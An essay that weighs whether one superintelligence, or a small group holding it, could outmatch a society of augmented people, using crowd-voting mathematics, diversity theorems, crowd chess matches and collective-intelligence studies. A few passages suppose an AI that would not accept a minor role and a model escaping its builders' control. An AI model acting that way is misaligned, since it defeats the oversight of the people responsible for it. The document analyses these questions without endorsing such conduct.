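# Can one smarter mind, or a small group, outmatch a society of augmented people and machines that improve together?

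## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in nearly all mental work. Researchers and futurists who expect one disagree about how far ahead of everyone else it will be. Some expect the first superintelligence to be a single AI, perhaps controlled by a small group, that leaves the rest of the world behind. Others expect a whole society to improve together, as people gain better tools, enhanced biology and their own AI systems, so that no member ever gets far ahead. The idea of a single dominant machine goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would surpass people in every intellectual activity, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts, and called it the last invention people would ever need to make.

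Advocates of both pictures shared a stage in June 2001 at EXTRO-5, a conference in San Jose. Its host, the Extropy Institute, promoted using technology to lengthen life and raise intelligence. Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001) reported that the Extropians defined themselves against entropy, the idea that all things run down. The programme in the institute's *Extro Conferences* lists a panel titled "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence" with the institute's president, Max More, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, the AI developer Peter Voss and the software designer and novelist Marc Stiegler. More had proposed the panel's question in *EXTRO-5* (2001), a planning message from that March, which asked whether people can keep up with AIs by integrating with technology.

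Sandberg expected intelligence to rise gradually and across society as people augmented themselves, not through single projects or a few highly augmented individuals. Voss replied that machines are easier to improve than brains. Stiegler expected a worldwide network of people to absorb any "brain in a box", but Voss doubted that such a mind would accept a minor role.

Voss's reply to Sandberg is weaker than it seems. Even if machines are far easier to improve than brains, society still improves together as long as everyone can buy the improved machines, and Sandberg would be wrong only about the means. Voss must also assume that whoever improves the machine keeps it for themselves. His answer to Stiegler is instead about what the machine would want, and whether a network of people could hold it to terms it disliked.

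Twenty-five years later the same circle was still arguing. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate that January, introduced by Voss, between More, Sandberg, the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One suggestion was that if nobody can make powerful AI share human values, the safer path may be for people to augment their own brains and evolve alongside the technology. Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence built by today's methods to kill everyone, was sceptical.

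Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also defend Stiegler's network. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the vision of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that language let knowledge pile up across generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. In their account, each of these jumps came from a new way of joining minds together, not from a better brain. They expect the next jump to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents.

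The history is right, but Voss would object that it leaves something out. Until now nobody could upgrade the individual brain, so social organisation was the only way to become more capable, but engineers can edit a machine.

The right policy depends on who is right. Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. Evans and colleagues think a single giant mind may never exist, and instead of building policy around preventing one, they would work on institutions in which AI systems check one another.

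### The terms

Augmentation means raising a person's mental ability through biology, implants or tools, including AI. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program of about half a million lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks by supervising an AI that wrote the code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the achievements of current AI, but one could just as fairly credit it to an augmented programmer.

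Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together, as distinct from its best member's ability to solve them alone. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. The paper uses human organisations as evidence about what superhuman intelligence might be like, and gives several reasons why a group might do better than a person. The simplest is that a group can do more work. A large accounting firm completes more audits than one accountant, though output seldom grows in proportion to staff. Learning a method from someone else is also easier than discovering it, and specialists can together make things that none of them could make alone. Group members also reject one another's bad suggestions, and when many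 people estimate the same quantity, their random errors tend to cancel in the average.

Old experiments support some of this. In a 1932 study by Shaw that AI Impacts summarises, groups of four solved logical and spatial puzzles much more often than individuals did, though nobody solved two of the puzzles. Even on those two, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a game of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments tested small groups on small puzzles, and AI Impacts' overall finding concerns groups whose members are on average about as able as the individual they face. A superintelligence would be much more able than any member of the group it faced.

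Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here, a fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years to decades. For example, if a laboratory's system matches an ordinary researcher in January and far outperforms every research institute in the world by March, the takeoff is fast. If the same transition lasts into the 2040s, it is slow.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in ability helps produce the next. An AI system might select or write the training data for its successor, which then does the same job better for the next system. Genewein and colleagues think something like this is plausibly happening already. They also warn that such loops often level off, or degrade when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Societies have such loops too, since people use good tools to build better ones. A long debate between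 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson centred on whether one project's private loop could outrun the one everybody else shares.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divided superintelligence into three kinds.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted on organism.earth, is a computer emulation of a human brain running 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would provide 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

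Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds that together far outstrip any existing system across many general fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that he reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups, so a present-day company is collectively intelligent but not a collective superintelligence. Millions of copies of one capable AI, working in parallel and pooling what they learn, might qualify. A collective superintelligence does best on problems with parts that can be solved at the same time and checked separately.

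A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. The usual illustration is the gap between people and other animals. An ape would not work out algebra even if it had a thousand years, and a quality superintelligence might be ahead of people by roughly as much as people are ahead of apes.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of looking up a fact online to show how the kinds of superintelligence differ. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Bostrom says the kinds differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A society whose only strength is its numbers could therefore eventually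 produce a faster or deeper mind, though it might take a long time and a rival might get there first.

### Three meanings of "outmatch"

To outmatch another party can mean to solve harder problems, to improve faster, or to win a conflict with it. Sandberg and Voss were arguing mainly about improvement, and Stiegler and Voss about conflict. People constantly shift between these meanings, usually from "smarter" to "in charge", although a party can easily win in one sense and lose in another.

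A company can far outperform its individual members at some tasks but not others. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves and would still have lost to the world champion.

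Even where the company is better at solving problems, it is bad at improving itself. Arbital points out that few corporations use even an internal prediction market, which pools employees' knowledge by letting them bet on outcomes. A company relies on human brains for its basic thinking, and it cannot redesign them. Attempts to overhaul the rest of how it works tend to end in bureaucracy.

A party can improve faster than a society and still be weaker for years. Suppose a newcomer has a thousandth of a society's ability, on any chosen scale, and doubles its ability every year while the society's grows by 10%. The newcomer draws level after ln(1000) / ln(2/1.1) years, or about eleven and a half. A society that notices from the start has more than a decade to copy the newcomer, hire it or shut it down.

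The smarter side does not always win a conflict. An aircraft maker may understand wings better than every official in the government that regulates it, but the government can still prosecute its directors. Under Yudkowsky's treaty, states that could never design a superintelligence could likewise destroy the building in which someone else was making one. Time also matters, because an organisation can be much smarter than a person over a year but no smarter over ten seconds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retail chain Target. Target may have spent months working out clever procedures against theft, but during the theft it has one employee by the door, who reacts no faster than any other person.

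None of the three meanings includes wisdom. Bostrom says outright that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser, or better off.

### Who is on which side

The comparison is slippery even with the meanings kept apart, because each side contains pieces of the other.

Organisations are already superhuman in some respects, because numbers and organisation make groups better than their members at some kinds of work. Some people go further and argue that companies are superintelligences, so if the world has survived them, perhaps it can survive a superintelligent machine. A commenter on the AI Impacts article objected that a strong chess program is so far beyond an ordinary player that the player can never point to a better move, whereas outsiders often see a company's mistakes years before it corrects them. Its share price may even jump on the day it finally dismisses the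 chief executive. AI Impacts replied that efficiency is relative, and that a company might still be efficient compared with some people even though markets do better. The commenter has the stronger argument about the word "superintelligence", but the objection doesn't refute the more modest claim that groups can outperform their members.

AI Impacts itself lists ways in which the analogy with companies fails. A fence that holds people in will not hold software, and nobody can split a person's mind into modules and recombine them, as one might with a machine. The analogy is more useful for judging what societies can do than what a machine could do.

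The human side also changes as people gain new tools. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the task. They rule this out by limiting the human experts in their benchmark to tools available in 2010. That limit is sensible for a definition but would make a contest unrealistic, since the people a superintelligence actually meets will have whatever tools exist at the time.

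The single mind may not be one mind, either. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running at once. Evans and colleagues go further, reporting that even within one instance, reasoning models get hard questions right partly by staging arguments between different points of view. They say much the same of people. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe. All of this may be true without resolving Voss's worry, because one owner could still control a million copies.

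So access separates the two sides, not the number of minds or the material they run on. One side is a single AI system, in any number of copies, or a small group with exclusive access to it. The other side is everyone else, with the tools they have, including all the AI they can use.

Drawing the line there settles most of the awkward cases. A company of brilliant people who work with publicly available models is part of the society, even if it is far ahead of its competitors. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own staff is outside it. If the laboratory starts to sell access, its advantage shrinks to whatever it still holds back. The advantage also shrinks if thieves copy the model and spread it. If the model escapes its builders' control, it is outside the society on its own, and its builders become part of the society.

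## When many weaker minds can equal one stronger mind

The people outside such a laboratory outnumber those inside it by millions to one. How far their numbers can make up for lesser ability depends on how they combine their work. A group can let everyone try and keep the best attempt, take a vote or an average, divide the work, or pass one problem around so that each member tries a different method.

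### Keeping the best of many attempts

Best-of-N means making N independent attempts at a task and keeping the best one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five attempts that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A single attempt scores 5.4 on average. Keeping the better of two attempts raises the average to 7.1, and keeping the best of all five gives 9.

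If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is very slow. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top scorer among a thousand people would average about 149, and the top scorer among a million only about 173.

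Now take a mind whose typical attempt is six standard deviations above the ordinary mean. An ordinary attempt gets that high with probability p, which is about one in a billion. The chance that at least one of N attempts does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and this reaches one half when N is about ln 2 / p, or 700 million. The number depends enormously on how far ahead the stronger mind is:

| Stronger mind's lead, in standard deviations | Ordinary attempts for an even chance of one match |
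|---|---|
| 3 | about 500 |
| 4 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | about 2.4 million |
| 6 | about 700 million |
| 7 | about 540 billion |

If everyone alive made one attempt, humanity would probably match the mind at six and almost certainly fail to match the one at seven.

The table also shows why augmentation matters more than headcount. If better tools raise everybody's average by one standard deviation, a mind that was six standard deviations above the average is now five above it, and 2.4 million attempts are as likely to match it as 700 million were before. Wang and colleagues quantify the same trade-off for AI agents. Suppose a budget covers either 200 attempts with one method or 20 with a method that uses ten times as much per attempt. If both methods had the same average, the best of 20 attempts would typically be only 0.88 standard deviations below the best of 200, so the second method wins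 if it raises the average by more than that. In their experiments, small teams of AI agents often did.

Nobody knows whether the bell curve holds six standard deviations out, and for long chains of reasoning it can greatly overestimate a weaker mind's chance of success. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, all of which must be right. Someone who gets each step right 60% of the time would need about 86 billion complete attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while a mind that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds about three times in five. But if a colleague can check each step before the next begins, and each new try at a failed step is independent of the last, the weaker person needs an average of about 83 tries at single steps to finish the proof.

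So best-of-N depends mostly on checking. Someone must pick the one brilliant attempt out of 700 million, and a checker who wrongly passes one bad attempt in a million would also pass about 700 bad ones. Software can check a formal proof in mathematics, and every task that Wang and colleagues used had an automatic scorer, but a plan for a war or an economy has none. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, similarly found that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

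### Voting and averaging

A vote works even if nobody can recognise the right answer. The classic result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, state it, if voters are right more than half the time on average, the majority is more likely to be right than an individual with that average. For an odd number N of independent voters who are each right with probability p,

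P(majority is right) = the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes things worse.

Voting can also bring out knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with four options, 50 of them know the answer, and the other 950 guess at random. The guesses spread almost evenly, so the 50 informed votes put the right answer first about 97% of the time, and nobody needs to know who the 50 are. But if a tenth of the uninformed pick the same tempting wrong answer instead of guessing at random, that answer gets 95 extra votes, and the crowd will usually choose it.

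Shared errors are the main limit on what a crowd can do. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. When N people with equally large errors average their estimates, the variance of the result is (1 + (N − 1)r) / N times that of one person, a formula that Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use for groups of AI agents. The crowd is therefore worth

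effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent people, which never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of 101 is worth about nine independent people, and a crowd of a billion is still worth slightly fewer than ten.

How far a crowd's vote can be trusted also depends on how people share their errors, so measuring the correlation alone is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' model, people think independently on most questions but vote as a single block on the rest. If the correlation is 0.1 and each person is right 60% of the time, even an infinite crowd is right only 96% of the time, because it does no better than one person on the block votes. Questions might instead vary smoothly in how misleading they are, with the share of people who answer correctly following a rough bell curve around 60%. The same correlation then limits an infinite crowd to about 74% accuracy.

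These limits hurt both sides. A million copies of one AI system, given the same evidence, will tend to make the same mistakes, so their owner gains little by letting them vote. A society starts with more varied members but can lose that advantage if everybody consults the same two or three models. If the correlation between people's errors rises from 0.05 to 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most about three independent people, down from 20.

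### Dividing the work

Specialists who each do part of a job avoid much of this trouble, since they need not all answer the same question. They run into a limit on time instead. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from N workers when a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish ten times as fast. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the rest of the work divides perfectly and that coordination takes no time. In research, doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of discovery, an effect known as the parallelisation penalty.

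A faster mind speeds up every step that consists of thinking, including steps that must be done in order. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks. Ten of those weeks are sequential, and two of the ten are spent waiting for a chemical reaction that nobody can hurry. An unlimited number of ordinary people would need ten weeks. A single mind that thinks 100 times as fast would need about three weeks, one for the thinking and two for the reaction. Any mind more than about twelve times as fast as a person would finish before the crowd.

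The law limits fast minds too. Bostrom's emulation, which runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain, would still wait two weeks for the reaction. If experiments of fixed length take up half the time in a field, faster thinking can at most halve the total, unless cleverer thinking also makes some of the experiments unnecessary.

Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed up a single project, but a society can run many projects at once. If a thousand research groups each work on a different project, each project may take longer than it would take the fast mind, but the society may still finish more of them in a year. This doesn't help if everything depends on one project, such as a defence against a particular weapon.

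People can take turns on sequential work. Each person must still wait for the previous one to finish, but the final answer may be better. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared chains, in which each person built on the previous person's solution, with groups whose members worked separately and kept the best result. Which method did better depended on the individuals' skill and the problem's complexity.

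### Pooling different methods

Taking turns is most useful when people get stuck in different places. Hong and Page built a theory on this idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Scott Page later summed up the theory as "diversity trumps ability", and wrote in 2007 that this claim was true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true.

Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is best. Everyone agrees on how good each answer is. A solver starts from some answer and moves to another that is at least as good, and running the same solver again changes nothing. A group works by relay: each member starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve on the result. Hong and Page then assume that:

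- every solver, working alone, misses the best answer from at least one starting point
- from every answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these assumptions, if the crowd is big enough, there are group sizes at which a randomly chosen group is certain to outperform an equally large group of the crowd's best individuals.

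Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four answers and three solvers.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 has the best average, 3/4, against 11/16 for each of the others. But it gets stuck at b, and a hundred copies of it would get stuck there too. Solver 2 can move from b to c, so solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d.

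In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as published, because it needed the further assumption that no two answers are equally good. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. She imagined a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, so the "random" group contains every solver. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver at least fifty times, so the group of "best" solvers is fifty copies of one solver. The assumptions guarantee that all six together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, so the random group does better. This doesn't help an employer, who cannot hire fifty people from a pool of six. Copies of a person would also divide the work of painting a house, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall.

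Romaniega illustrates that last complaint with a thought experiment about the mathematician Terence Tao. Under the theorem's assumptions, turning one Tao into a hundred would add nothing, although in reality the hundred Taos would surely split up the problem. Copying is one of the main advantages an AI system would have, so a theorem that assumes copies add nothing can't show that a society would beat a superintelligence with a million copies.

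Romaniega goes too far, however, when he states that no group without solver 1 can outperform it in his example. The weaker solvers 2 and 3 together get from a or b to c, so they average 13/16 against 3/4 for solver 1, the strongest. They do this even though they find the best answer only when they start there.

Kuehn (2017) defended Hong and Page in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*. He called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and thought she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. But he valued her point about randomness, which concerned the computer simulation in the other half of Hong and Page's paper.

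In the simulation, the possible answers form a loop of 2,000 points with random heights, and each solver is a list of three step lengths. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 looks four points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries twelve, then five, and stops when none of the three leads higher. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 such loops. Groups of the nine best solvers averaged 92.53 out of a possible 100, groups of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

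Diversity explains the random groups' success, as Grim and colleagues and Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued. Thompson credited randomness, which helps many algorithms, because groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random ones. But she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares two solvers' lists position by position. It counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both solvers look at the same three distances. When Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many distances as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones.

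Their own results undermine the slogan, though. On a completely random landscape, a solver that does well once will probably do badly on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby answers had similar values and skill on one problem carried over to others. Beyond a modest amount of smoothing, the best solvers narrowly beat random groups (0.760 to 0.756 at one setting). The random groups won again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concluded that such models give no reliable evidence of whether and when diversity beats ability. Earlier experiments, described in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, suggest that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a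 quantity, and ability more when they face hard technical or mathematical problems.

The case for many weaker minds assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. That is plausible among scientists with different training, but it is the weak point of the case against a superintelligence, which may get stuck only on problems that would defeat everybody else much sooner. Society needs people who can make progress where the machine has stopped, and being different from the machine doesn't ensure that.

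### One stronger agent or more agents

Adding minds costs money, and so does improving one. Liu and colleagues ask which is the better use of a fixed budget when AI agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote.

They measure an agent by its edge over chance, which is twice its accuracy minus one, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. While the edge is small, it grows in proportion to x^β, where x is the amount of computing given to that one agent and β varies with the model and the task.

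The alternative is a tree of agents. Agents vote in groups of b, and each group passes its verdict up to the next level, where the verdicts are voted on in turn. The tree is needed only because each agent can read a limited number of messages. An agent without that limit would do at least as well by reading everything itself, since summarizing can only lose information.

Each level of the tree multiplies a small edge by roughly

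α = γ × (r + (1 − r) × g)

Here γ is the fraction of the edge that messages preserve, r is the correlation between agents' errors, and g is the boost from a vote among independent agents. For groups of b agents, g equals b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1), which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If α is 1 or less, each extra level brings the answer closer to a coin toss. For groups of five whose messages preserve 60% of the edge, this happens once the correlation passes about 0.24. If α is above 1, the edge grows with each level until it reaches a plateau, which is below perfect accuracy if messages lose any of the edge.

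During that growth, N agents have an edge proportional to N^s, where s = ln α / ln b. Spending on more agents is better than spending on one when s is greater than β. For example, if groups of five have a correlation of 0.1 and their messages preserve 90% of the edge, s is about 0.30. A tenfold budget spent on more agents then roughly doubles the edge. Spending the same money on one agent multiplies the edge by 1.6 if β is 0.2 and by 2.5 if β is 0.4, so more agents are better only at the lower value of β.

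Liu and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed 1/2, because even perfectly independent votes strengthen a faint signal only in proportion to the square root of their number. In this model, adding voters therefore cannot outpace strengthening one agent on any task where β is 1/2 or more.

The model is deliberately simple. Its agents send one-bit messages and cannot divide up a task or check an answer, so it covers voting but not the methods that help groups most. The paper's simulations confirm the mathematics under the same assumptions, which is weaker evidence than a test on real agents would be.

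A society and a laboratory also won't have equal budgets or equally good models. Suppose that on a very hard question the laboratory's private model is right 55% of the time and public models are right 51% of the time, so the private model's edge over chance is five times as large. With s at 0.30, the public would need about 230 models to match it, which is affordable. But if the public models are near-copies and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to about 23,000.

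## How groups of people have done against the best individuals and machines

Real groups also argue, follow leaders and miscount votes, and voting formulas leave all of that out. Chess and Go are unusually clean tests because the rules are fixed and ratings give some idea of how much stronger one side is.

### Three matches

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, counted more than 58,000 voters. They had 24 hours to answer each of Kasparov's moves, and their side played the move with the most votes. Four strong teenage players recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was ahead and put more energy into this game than into any other of his career.

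Little of the World's skill came from the voters. Microsoft reported that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that at least nine voters in ten saw only the coaches' suggestions, while 10 to 20 regulars on a bulletin board did the respected analysis. One coach, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, gathered that work into a public tree of moves and replies, so nobody wasted time on lines others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended. The new idea on move 10 was her own. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) recounts that she found it on an old pocket chess set and that it narrowly won the vote.

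The World made mistakes when this arrangement broke down. A draw seemed close at move 51, but an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. One team member then showed that this was possible by casting 5% of the votes in a later round himself. On move 54 the voters chose a move that loses against perfect play. On move 58 an email failure kept Krush's advice off the site, and the voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

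How big a gap had the World nearly closed? Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. If one side is rated D points below the other, and a draw counts as half a win, then

weaker side's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, the strongest grandmaster who worked with her. On those figures, Khalifman alone would have scored about 30% against Kasparov, and Krush 9% to 15%. The commenter thought the crowd hardly mattered, because the bad votes were scattered over many silly moves and the good votes followed the experts. He also thought a day per move removes much of a champion's advantage, because anybody can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions through Krush. If both are right, the match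 is more evidence for a well-run team of experts than for a large number of participants.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, faced a larger crowd in 2025. *Announcing*, the organiser's notice of the match, predicted that he would almost definitely win, "by a wide margin". Again the crowd played the move with the most votes after 24 hours, and five coaches advised it. The pieces started in shuffled positions, which made memorised openings useless. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes and forced a draw after 32 moves.

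The crowd nearly lost a piece on move 5, when 35% voted for a blunder and a sounder move won by only 700 votes. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, the coach Dane Mattson, writing as Fischwitsch, describes how the team then organised itself. Members agreed on which moves to avoid before discussing which to play, and they chose replies in advance so that early votes would go to a good move. On move 12 the crowd pushed a pawn against its coaches' advice. Carlsen was pleased at first, but later decided that it was a good move.

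The crowd nearly gave away a piece, which it would not have done if it had simply been copying a computer. Some voters may still have used chess software, since free programs in 2025 were much stronger than Carlsen and nobody could have stopped every voter from using them.

One draw is also a small sample. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd before Kasparov's game, and Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, also reports that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 and drew against a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. In these six games, the crowds drew twice and never won.

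In a harder test in May 2017, five leading Chinese Go professionals, all of them world champions, played together against AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) describes them debating moves around their own study board. They did not put moves to a vote. The team resigned, and the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that they never had a real chance in the 254-move game.

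The five were far better players than the average chess voter and could talk face to face, so poor coordination is an unlikely explanation for their loss. They also faced a much larger gap in strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Master, the version that played in 2017, at 4,858 and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so Master was roughly 1,200 points ahead of them. At that distance, the weaker side can expect to win about one game in a thousand.

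That figure is uncertain because it depends partly on games between programs. The direct evidence is Master's 60–0 record against top professionals online, and even a 500-point gap would produce such a run about 4% of the time. Still, good organisation brought chess teams close to opponents rated a few hundred points above their best members, but it did not visibly help the Go team against an opponent with a much larger lead.

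### Is there such a thing as a smart group?

If organisation matters this much, some groups should be better than others at almost everything. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 699 people in groups of two to five. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals from this pattern. Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups.

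In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over scarce resources. They then played draughts against a computer. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next explained only 18%. In a second study of 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains 30% to 50% of the variation.

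Across both studies, a group's score on this factor correlated only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with its best member's intelligence, so the best member's score explained less than 4% of the variation between groups. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) came to the opposite conclusion. In its three similar studies, with 312 people, individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group performance. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the correlations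 they were looking for. But the review found little support for IQ either. In the 366 groups for which it had the data, average IQ had a correlation of just 0.06 with performance on a separate task, compared with about 0.28 in earlier reviews.

A larger analysis the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supported the factor. It pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found that how members worked together predicted a group's score about twice as well as their individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote it, so it doesn't settle whether other laboratories can reproduce the result. A later study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between how well a group did and its turn-taking, emotional perceptiveness or share of women, although groups of conscientious people did somewhat better.

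Even if Woolley is right, we can't infer much about a superintelligence from her result. Ordinary volunteers differ only modestly in intelligence, and averaging within groups shrinks the differences. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9. A weak correlation between average IQ and group performance within that range can't show that a far more capable member, or opponent, would make little difference.

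### Teams and lone authors

Research offers a much bigger sample, and the work takes years instead of hours. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers at the start of that period and 2.1 times as many at the end, when they were also 6.3 times as likely to reach a thousand citations. Excluding authors' citations of their own work reduced the advantage by only 5% to 10% in the fields where it made a difference.

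This doesn't prove that teams think better, because ambitious projects attract money and collaborators, and an experiment that needs a particle accelerator will never have a single author.

Citations can also hide what kind of contribution a paper makes. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects with an index of disruption:

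D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D is high when none of the works that cite a paper also cite its references, and negative when they all do. As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this index, and patents by about 30. Wu and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes.

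Small teams seem to open new research directions and large teams to develop them, and a society with thousands of research groups does both. A laboratory could also divide copies of its model into small teams, but they would be less varied than the society's groups. Even an author who works alone starts from what other people have written.

### Accumulated culture

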